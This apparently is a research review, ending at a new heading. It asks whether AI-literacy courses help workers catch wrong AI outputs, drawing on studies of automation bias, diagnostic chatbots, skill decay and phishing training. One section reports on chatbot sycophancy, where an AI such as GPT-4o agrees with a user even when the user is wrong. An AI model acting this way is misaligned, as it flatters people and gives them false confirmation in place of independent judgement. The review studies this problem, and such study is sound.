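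Self-ratings and test results differ partly because people have no common standard for rating themselves. A caseworker who has used a chatbot for a year may give herself a four for AI skills because her colleagues have never tried one, while a software engineer who works with better engineers may give himself only a three. People can also mistake familiar vocabulary for understanding. The same problem occurs outside AI. In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's opinions of their own abilities and their performance.

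A good course can lower people's ratings of their own understanding. Suppose a caseworker rates her understanding of the risk score as four out of five. The course then shows her how the system merges records, which she had never thought about, and she lowers her rating to three. She knows more than before, but the office's survey shows a worse result than if the course had taught her nothing.

Performance tests avoid these problems but can still measure the wrong thing. A test might cover how machine learning works when the job is to notice that an AI system's score is wrong. Velasco and colleagues observe that corporate training often favours productivity and tool use, whereas responsible use also requires knowing how the systems fail. A caseworker could earn full marks for writing clear prompts without learning how to check a score.

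### The same topic as a recall question and a task

Even a quiz on the right topic can stop short of the skill. Here is a recall question that the benefits office might put at the end of its course:

*Which of these can make a risk score wrong?*

- *The system has merged the records of two people with the same name.*
- *The claimant has asked for a paper form.*
- *The caseworker has opened the file twice.*
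- *The office has moved to a new building.*

Almost anyone could pick the first option without taking the course. Harder options would help, but they would still reveal that records can be merged.

A task question on the same topic would give her a file and ask what she would do with the claim, and why:

| Item in the file | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Risk score | 91 |
| Claimant's date of birth | 14 June 1988 |
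| Payslips, March to May | £640, £655, £640 |
| Recorded earnings, March to May | £2,480, £2,495, £2,480 |
| Source of recorded earnings | Employer A; Employer B |
| Date of birth held by Employer B | 2 November 1971 |

To answer well, the caseworker has to see that the recorded earnings exceed the payslips by exactly £1,840 a month, trace the difference to Employer B and notice that Employer B's worker was born in 1971. She can then set the score aside and report the merged record. A caseworker who opens an investigation into an undeclared second job has followed an incorrect score. One who asks the claimant for more papers has avoided the worst outcome but missed evidence she already had.

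The office could add a second file to catch caseworkers who distrust every high score. This file would be identical to the first except that Employer B's record has the claimant's own date of birth, so the second job may be real and the score deserves attention. A caseworker who treats both files the same way hasn't shown that she can tell a wrong score from a right one, even if she answered the recall question correctly.

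The recall question has some use, though a wrong answer is more informative than a right one because the question is easy. If a caseworker still didn't know after the course that records could be merged, she would be less likely to look for the signs, and the office could quickly correct the mistake.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

An AI course might also do harm if it made people more confident without making them better at judging AI output. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, then asked how many they thought they had got right. Participants scored about three points higher with the AI than people normally do on these problems, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

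People who scored higher for AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less precise. A second study with 452 people produced similar results.

Fernandes and colleagues didn't train anyone, so their results don't show that AI courses cause overconfidence. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways. The study also measured AI literacy with a questionnaire on which people rated themselves. People who rate their knowledge of AI generously may also guess their scores generously, which could produce some of the relation between literacy and overconfidence. Finally, participants solved problems with an AI system, which isn't quite the same as watching one for mistakes.

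The finding casts more doubt on the self-rating scales than on the courses. If the benefits office chose overseers by who felt most knowledgeable about AI, it might pick people who were unusually bad at noticing when they and the system were both wrong. It would do better to ask caseworkers, after each practice file, how sure they were of their decision. Those who were often sure but wrong would need different help from those who were right but hesitant.

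### Courses in comparing faces

Researchers have tested professional training directly in one job that is close to AI oversight. When police or passport officers search a database with face-recognition software, the system returns a list of people who resemble the person in the photo, and a member of staff has to decide whether any of them is the same person. In a 2015 study of a system that screens passport applications, David White and colleagues found that participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Trained passport officers did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, though they had much more training and experience, and agencies may have picked people with a talent for the task.

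Agencies send staff on courses to improve their face comparison. For *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Alice Towler, White and other colleagues reviewed the content of 11 courses for police, security and intelligence staff and tested four typical ones. The trainees, 152 novices and 236 specialists, took face-comparison tests before and after the training. The researchers knew that the trainees had attended, so a completion record would have been accurate.

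The short courses, which lasted an hour or half a day, did not improve accuracy. Towler and colleagues describe the evidence of no improvement as very strong, which is a stronger claim than that a small study found no benefit. Yet 93% of the trainees believed they had improved.

A three-day course did somewhat better. It taught trainees to compare faces feature by feature, as forensic examiners do, and their accuracy rose slightly on some tests but not on others. The trainees still didn't perform in the distinctive way that experienced examiners do. Towler and colleagues thought that longer courses, mentoring and sustained practice should be properly tested. Their results don't rule out that some training can help, and comparing faces may be harder to teach than comparing payslips with an earnings record, where a caseworker can learn exactly which numbers to look at.

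The tests that exposed the problem were simple. Trainees judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and the researchers already knew the answers. An agency could have tested its own courses this way years earlier. If it had relied on attendance lists and feedback forms instead, it would have seen full classes and satisfied trainees, and had good reason to book the half-day course again.

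## Does training help people catch wrong AI outputs?

Researchers can test AI training much as Towler and colleagues tested the face-comparison courses, with material whose right answers they already know. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for such a test with physicians in Pakistan, and the results later appeared in the journal NEJM AI. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, four times as long as Remote's compulsory course. The training covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

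Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to marked the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

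Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 18.9). An earlier version of the paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave a slightly wider interval of 8.3 to 19.7. It also reported that the physicians' preferred diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% of the time with partly wrong advice.

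The planted errors may have done more harm than these averages show, because half of the cases in the affected group contained no planted error and physicians could ignore ChatGPT. About 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

The trial is good evidence that people with a fair amount of AI training remain vulnerable to wrong advice, so an employer can't assume that staff will resist it after a 20-hour course. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the training halved the loss. If they would have lost 14 points, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 10, it made things worse. The published figures are compatible with all three possibilities. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic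 reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians, can't settle the question either, because they had all trained in AI too.

Job experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI outputs. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They were more than twice as likely as inexperienced radiologists to be right despite a wrong suggestion, but they still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly. Years of reading mammograms are very different from a course about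 AI, and to find out what a course adds, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others.

### Reading about AI errors

The simplest training is a text that explains how AI systems go wrong. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one such text with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read the full text, which explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only its introduction, which described ChatGPT's strengths. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

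The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong. For each puzzle, students first chose whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined it, they could pick one of four other answers.

| | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full text | 48.7% | 36.8% |
| Read only the introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |

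Chance could easily explain the difference in the first column. The difference in the second column is larger and less likely to be due to chance, although it still comes from only 36 people. Taken at face value, these results mean the text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime) to separate these two effects. It compares the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs a person flags, with the false alarm rate, the share of right outputs the person flags by mistake:

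d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means a person rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and higher values mean the person tells them apart better. Students who read the full text rejected 51.3% of wrong answers and 36.8% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.03 − (−0.34), or about 0.4. For the other students, d′ is about 0.7. This rough calculation from group averages gives no sign that reading the text improved students' judgement.

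The harm done by extra suspicion depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment it was wrong half the time, far more than most offices would tolerate. Suppose only ten answers in every 100 are wrong and people behave as these students did. Those who read the text would accept about 0.7 fewer wrong answers and reject about 16 more right ones, or about 22 needless rejections for each extra error caught. If each needless rejection takes up five minutes of a caseworker's time, catching one more error takes nearly two hours.

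The way Puppart and Aru counted rejections may exaggerate the problem. They counted students as rejecting ChatGPT's answer even if they declined it only to work out the puzzle alone, and they removed that answer from the list, so those students could not choose it later. A caseworker who sets a score aside to read the file can still agree with the score afterwards, and she has done her job properly if she does.

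The study is also too small to show that such texts don't work. The averages and the spread of results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 points in the acceptance of wrong answers to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru suggest that any real effect is unlikely to be large, but these results don't rule out a fall of 27 points, which would be a large effect.

Puppart and Aru excluded five more students for spending less than 30 seconds on the full text. A learning management system could have recorded all five as having completed it. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of how the text affects people who read it, but an employer who assigns the same text will have some staff who spend as little time on it.

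The students may already have known about ChatGPT's mistakes. Those who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations. They also took no more time than the other group to decide whether to accept an answer. Across both groups, students who took more time accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

Other short texts have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which warning people that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. That warning may have helped because people learned from it when to be suspicious, which is easier to act on than a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

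General calls for scepticism have done worse. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images using AI advice that the researchers made less accurate as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

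In an older aviation experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions. Training focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing what the system didn't flag). According to *Check the box!*, a later study of AI in personnel selection, the instructors also encouraged the trained participants to verify the system's output. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this encouragement and not from learning about the bias.

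The different results for the two errors make sense, because wrong advice appears on the screen, where it can remind a trained person to check it. When the system misses a problem, no warning appears, so the person has to remember to check without a prompt. A caseworker who has learned about automation bias might open the payslips for a claim that scores 91, but approve one that scores 6 without checking them.

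### Lessons in using AI

Courses that teach people to get more out of AI tools may make them worse at noticing the tools' mistakes. The best-known evidence is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4, then a leading model, tended to get it wrong. The consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews to reach the right recommendation.

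About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the answer right, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4. Among those who had GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write good prompts, only about 60% did. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so this is a fair comparison between AI users with and without some training.

The overview taught consultants to use GPT-4 well, not to oversee it, and may have made them more confident in its answers. The result therefore doesn't show that a course in oversight would do harm. The experiment is also more than three years old, and a newer model might solve the problem that GPT-4 failed to solve. But the experiment does show that an employer shouldn't count a prompting course as preparation for overseeing AI, even if training records list both kinds of course under "AI skills".

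A more recent experiment taught people to prompt more critically. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. The 60 adult participants had an average age of 50 and little experience with chatbots. They ranked items by usefulness in imagined survival situations, first alone and then, after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o, in a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

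All 60 participants watched a video about AI literacy, which included a warning about sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with five general tips on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to notice when the AI was just agreeing with them. They also learned five techniques for preventing it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism or evidence.

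The special training changed how people and AI worked together, but it didn't make people's final rankings more accurate. GPT-4o repeated about as many of their mistaken choices as before, although the odds of it putting them in exactly the same position in the ranking fell to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. Both groups had seen the general video, so the experiment can't show whether people who watched it did better than people with no training.

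Chatbot sycophancy creates a problem that doesn't arise with the benefits office's risk score. A caseworker might write to a chatbot, "This claimant seems to have a second job. Do you agree?" If the chatbot agrees, she may take its reply as independent support when it is only repeating her suspicion. She would have to notice her own mistake as well as the chatbot's, and a course that teaches only how AI systems fail might not prepare her for that.

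Some other recent trials of AI training with adults don't test whether people can catch wrong outputs. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had 141 people play the role of a language model as it learns, and compared them with 133 who did not. The role-players reported higher AI literacy, but the study was about persuasion.

### Practice with failures

Some training lets people experience a system's mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a small but careful test of this approach. The researchers asked 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and used the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check everything the aid told them by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows. They also had two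 minor tasks to keep them busy.

On the first day, all the students spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. On the second day, they practised with the aid in three 20-minute sessions. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it stayed silent during two of the ten faults. After each session, the researchers told the students how many faults they had detected, so anyone who had overlooked a failure found out.

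The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with silent failures. The students who had practised had also checked the readings more often while the aid reported that all was well, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

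This is the clearest evidence in the field that practice can work where information does not. The two groups differed only in their experience of failure. Both had the same amount of training, heard the same warning and knew how to find faults without the aid.

The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of failure. For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong cause. About 74% of the students started the wrong repair, and the share was nearly the same in both groups. Those who had practised with silent failures had learned not to rely on the aid to raise an alarm, but they still trusted its diagnoses as much as the other students did.

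Two years earlier, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper ran an experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Bahner and colleagues report that the participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur, but didn't look at the system more often while the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function they had seen fail and kept trusting the other.

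An office that trains caseworkers with practice files should therefore include every important kind of mistake. Files with only wrongly high scores might teach them to question a score of 91, but leave them just as likely to approve a claim with a wrongly low score. The practice files would also need to include plenty of correct scores. Bahner and colleagues didn't report whether students who had experienced failures wasted time on false alarms, so the improvement could have come with a drawback that their results don't show.

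People can also check the evidence and still miss an error. One in five of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. On average, though, the students who caught the error had been more thorough. During the first nine faults, they had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

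The students who had only heard a warning soon caught up. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of them overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. They seem to have learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with such an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They too reported strong effects from the failures themselves.

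Staff learn from mistakes at work only if they find out about them. In the spacecraft simulation, the life-support system went visibly out of its safe range. But a caseworker who accepts a score based on someone else's earnings may never find out, because the claimant doesn't appeal or a different team handles the appeal. She could make the same mistake for years and believe that the scores are reliable. Practice files with feedback may be the only place she finds out that she has accepted a wrong score.

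### A workshop for schoolchildren

A two-hour workshop also changed how French pupils used a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, from two year groups at one school. The workshop explained how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can still be wrong. Pupils then discussed faulty answers. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

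Two days later, they used a chatbot to work on six science problems that had not come up in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
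| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts could easily be due to chance, so the workshop didn't clearly make pupils reject prompts they should have used. Pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also followed the quality of the prompts more closely. This is a better result than Puppart and Aru found, where people who read the text became suspicious of both right and wrong answers.

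The evidence has some weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the pupils who attended may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and if they were less motivated, their absence made the workshop look more effective. The comparison group had no alternative lesson. For telling good prompts from poor ones, Clerc and colleagues calculated a d′ of 0.53 for the workshop group and 0.28 for the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

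The test also differed from oversight at work. Pupils had to notice that a question was incomplete and that the answer fell short, whereas the caseworker has to notice that a precise and plausible score is wrong. Still, the workshop group did better on problems from a subject they hadn't practised, which is encouraging for employers who can't write practice files for every AI tool their staff use.

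### Hearing both arguments first

People can also get help just before each decision. AI safety researchers study scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to check AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people for an experiment with difficult two-choice questions. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

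All participants could talk to GPT-4 before giving their final answer. Half of them first had to read its arguments for both answers, so that they would consider the alternative before accepting GPT-4's answer. This improved accuracy on questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose people answer 100 questions, of which GPT-4 gets 25 wrong. If reading both arguments raises their accuracy on those 25 by 12 percentage points and lowers it on the other 75 by four points, they gain three correct answers and lose three, so their total score stays the same. This could still be worthwhile for people who will face very serious errors, because they would catch more of the system's wrong answers.

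Reading arguments about one question is not training, and it doesn't show what people would do on the next question without the arguments.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in GPT-4's longer answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment by other researchers with more encouraging results, and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't. This is consistent with the results for experienced radiologists, and it suggests that the benefits office should teach caseworkers the benefit rules as thoroughly as it teaches them about AI.

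### Larger studies of students

Medical schools have begun to combine lectures on AI with practice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of the 185 students in the sample, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same.

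The chatbot misled two students for every five it helped, shortly after a lecture on its limitations. Students in both groups said it had influenced them more than did students whose answers stayed the same, which suggests that they knew it had influenced them but not whether it had helped. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, and every student had attended the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture reduced the number of students who were misled. Hayden and colleagues propose a discussion with teachers afterwards, where the 26 misled students would at least learn what had happened.

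A much larger trial in China could provide better evidence. Senhao Xiong enrolled 480 vocational students in 24 classes, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026). Over four weekly 45-minute lessons, some classes practised making career decisions with AI, some followed a structured procedure, some did both and some did neither. Students following the procedure stated the decision, reviewed the evidence, compared alternatives, set criteria and updated their choice. Teachers gradually withdrew the procedure to see whether students would keep using it on their own.

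The students who had practised with AI then received ten pieces of advice. Some were correct, while others contained a factual error, ignored one of the person's constraints, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. To get a point, a student had to treat the advice appropriately, reach a suitable decision and explain the action properly, so rejecting everything would score badly.

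The registry listed no results in late August 2026. Xiong registered the trial after it had finished, which makes it harder to confirm that he chose the main outcomes in advance. Dropout was also uneven. In one test of how students handled AI advice, 114 of the 120 students who had used both AI and the procedure took part, compared with 103 of the 120 who had used AI alone. If the missing students were mostly weak or mostly strong, the comparison would be misleading.

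### The studies compared

The table lists the experiments that tested people after some form of training. A dash means the study includes no comparison on that point.

| Study | People | Training time | Content | Comparison group | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Delay before test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 20 hours | AI capabilities, prompting, critical evaluation | Equally trained physicians with sound advice | Wrong advice cut scores by 14 points; effect of training unknown | – | Unclear |
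| Skitka and colleagues | Crews and people working alone | Unclear | Information on automation bias | People with other instructions | Fewer errors of commission, no fewer of omission | – | Unclear |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | About half of 758 consultants | Short overview | Prompting advice | GPT-4 users without the overview | About 60% correct against 70% | – | Same session |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school students | 4 minutes | Information | Students who read a short introduction | No clear change | Rose from 19% to 37% | Same session |
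| Koyuturk and colleagues | 60 adults | Two videos | Information and prompting techniques | People with general prompting tips | No gain in final accuracy | – | Same session |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 engineering students | 1 hour with the aid, after a day of manual training | Practice with missed alarms | People with a warning only | First missed alarm overlooked by 18% against 80%; no change for a wrong diagnosis | – | Same day |
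| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils | 2 hours | Information and practice | Pupils with no workshop | Acceptance of poor prompts 52% against 67% | No clear change | 2 days |
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 medical students | A lecture | Information | None | 26 did worse after using AI | – | Unclear |
| AEA RCT Registry (Xiong) | 480 vocational students | 3 hours | Structured decision practice | AI practice without the structure, among others | No results yet | No results yet | After support ended |

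Practising with mistakes has helped people catch wrong AI outputs more reliably than information alone. People who met failures or judged faulty answers during training later handled similar problems better. Among people who only read or heard about AI errors, the results range from fewer errors of commission to no clear improvement, and in one study people needlessly rejected more outputs. The evidence also suggests that people learn to watch for the particular kind of failure they practised with.

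That pattern rests on very little evidence. The strongest result for practice comes from a study of 23 engineering students using a machine that warned of spacecraft faults. The pupils who attended the workshop had more practice than Puppart and Aru's readers, but they also trained for about 28 times as long, which could explain their better results. Only Bahner and colleagues kept training time equal and varied the experience of failure. Few of the studies measured under-reliance, so it is mostly unknown how many correct outputs people rejected in order to catch the wrong ones.

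These studies also don't quite test what the benefits office needs, because the consultants learned to write prompts and the study of physicians had no untrained group for comparison. A better trial would give some caseworkers practice files with wrong scores, give others a course of the same length without them, and then compare how many errors each group caught in real claims and how many correct scores it questioned. The trial would also need to measure this months after the course. The longest delay stated in any of the published results is two days, but a caseworker who takes the course in January may not see a wrong score until June.

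## Does mandatory training still work months later, on the job?

To catch that wrong score in June, the caseworker has to remember the course for five months and apply it at her desk. The definition of transfer in *Transfer of Training* (Baldwin and Ford, 1988) includes both, but a quiz on the day of the course doesn't measure either.

*Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis of 89 studies on what predicts whether people use their training on the job. People were more likely to use it if they had higher cognitive ability, were conscientious and motivated, and worked in a supportive environment. These results show who is more likely to use training, but not how many people do.

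Most of these predictors mattered more for open skills, such as leadership, than for closed skills, such as operating a computer program. Overseeing a risk score involves both. Comparing payslips with recorded earnings is close to a closed skill, while deciding whether a mismatch means a second job or a merged record takes judgement. A manager who gives caseworkers time to follow up their doubts may therefore help most with this judgement, which is the hardest part of the task to teach.

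Blume and colleagues also found that these relationships looked stronger when one person supplied all the information at the same time. A caseworker who likes her job may report in one survey that her manager supports her and that she uses her training every day, even if she doesn't use it that often.

It is less clear whether making a course compulsory affects transfer. *Voluntary or mandatory training participation as a moderator*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 4,729 trainees, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Its main finding was that transfer was highest among trainees who wanted to master the material.

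### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is the standard work on forgetting. It collects studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without using or practising the skill. People lost almost nothing within a day. After more than a year, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations according to the paper's text, or about 1.3 according to its detailed results. A fall of 1.3 means the average person did worse than about 90% of people did when they finished the training.

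The figure for more than a year comes from only three data points. About half of the data points covered a week or less, and 88% came from laboratories. The average loss was also larger after one to seven days (1.01 standard deviations) than after one to three months (0.65), probably because the studies at each interval used different tasks. The results show that unused skills fade, but they aren't a reliable basis for estimating how much a caseworker would remember in June.

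Mental skills faded more than physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and accuracy faded more than speed (1.00 against 0.32). Checking a risk score is mental work that depends on accuracy, so it may be among the skills that fade faster.

Workplace training may hold up better than laboratory training. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a 2010 thesis, limited its meta-analysis to research relevant to organisations and found an average loss of 0.38. For periods longer than a day, losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the period.

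*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports, far more than the earlier reviews. It estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months without using the skill. It covers only skills that involve movement, such as medical procedures, so its estimate may not apply to reading a benefit claim. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation on the same research, cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they were certified.

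A caseworker who uses risk scores every day may still lose her ability to check them through lack of practice. If she opens the payslips only when something looks odd, and wrong scores are rare, she may hardly practise comparing scores with payslips. Letting the AI do the assessment could weaken her skills further.

### Fake emails at a hospital system

No large experiment has followed AI trainees at work for months. The closest well-measured comparison is training against phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender by email to get the reader to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers require staff to take a course on phishing and also send them harmless fakes. Staff know that these tests happen but not which emails are tests, so the number of clicks shows how they behave on an ordinary working day.

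In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. Every employee had to take a yearly online security course, with videos and quizzes on phishing and other threats. In an average month, 84% were up to date with the course.

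Employees who had just taken the course did not click less often than those who had taken it almost a year earlier, as they should have if the course worked and people gradually forgot it. After Ho and colleagues accounted for the month, the type of email and each person's earlier clicks, the odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every additional 30 days since the course. This change is tiny, could easily be due to chance, and is in the opposite direction from forgetting. An employee's completion date did not help predict whether they would click.

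This result has several possible explanations. The course may have had no effect. It may have protected people for well over a year, so that even those who were overdue still benefited. Or it may have worked for only a few days, too briefly to show up clearly in a comparison of months. The study could not settle this because it left out anyone the hospital had never assigned to the course. Earlier research makes lasting protection less likely. In the studies that Ho and colleagues review, scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their starting level within four or five months, or in one case within a month.

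The hospital also ran a randomized experiment on a second kind of training, which appeared as soon as an employee clicked on a fake email. In four of the five groups, employees who clicked saw advice that was either general or about that email, and either text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

On average, the four training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the group with no training. The table compares the simple average of the training groups with the untrained group for four of the ten emails.

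| Subject of the fake email | No training | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in the first month and the Outlook email in the last, the click rate would have dropped from about 31% to 2%. Without an untrained group for comparison, the hospital could have credited the training for that drop. The average also includes many people in the training groups who had received no advice because they had not yet clicked. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

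Most employees who did receive the advice ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% ended with the employee formally completing the material. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but those who completed more of the text pages were more likely to click. The researchers had not assigned anyone to finish the material, so both results could reflect differences in who chose to finish. Even so, a completion record was weak evidence of safer behavior for the interactive exercise and evidence of riskier behavior for the text pages.

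### Training that increased clicks

Lain and colleagues found a worse result in a 15-month randomised experiment at a large company, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021). According to Ho and colleagues, the experiment involved 14,000 employees and eight fake emails. Employees in the training group who clicked on a fake email saw a page of advice with a button for an optional exercise. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the group without training.

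A specialist company had designed the material according to established guidelines, so poor design is not an obvious explanation. Lain and colleagues suggest that employees may have misread the training page as a sign that their employer had protected them from a real attack, or may have trusted their employer's security too much in general. A caseworker could draw a similar conclusion from an AI course that describes how carefully the office monitors its risk score. The experiment is weaker evidence about compulsory courses, because employees could close the page without doing the exercise.

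In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training did reduce clicks slightly, but Ho and colleagues point out that it worked no better than emails warning people of consequences if they failed another test. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the reminder rather than the lesson. If the same is true of AI oversight, a short monthly message about recent wrong scores might achieve as much as an annual refresher course for much less money.

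Other training has done better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and staff at a university. Mindfulness-based training made people less likely to fall for a fake email than further training in rules for spotting such emails or no training. The fake email arrived ten days after the training, so the experiment shows that the content of training can matter, but not that the benefit lasts for months.

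### Phishing emails and wrong AI outputs

Phishing emails and wrong risk scores both look like ordinary ones. Staff are usually trying to get through a pile of work when they see them, and nothing signals when to be careful. The phishing results are therefore a good reason to doubt that an annual awareness course alone will make caseworkers check scores.

There are also reasons to expect better results from AI training than from phishing training. Criminals design phishing emails to deceive people and can change them when a trick stops working. A risk score isn't designed to deceive, and it may be wrong in the same way for months, so a course can teach caseworkers to look for that mistake. Caseworkers also have evidence to check the score against, and reviewing claims is their main job, whereas a nurse reads email between patients.

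Other differences favour phishing training. Employees have reason to distrust an email from a stranger, but the risk score comes from a system their own employer told them to use. Fake emails also test only for errors of commission, where people act on something false. They don't test for errors of omission, and counting clicks doesn't show how many genuine emails people ignored.

### Better results in workplace safety

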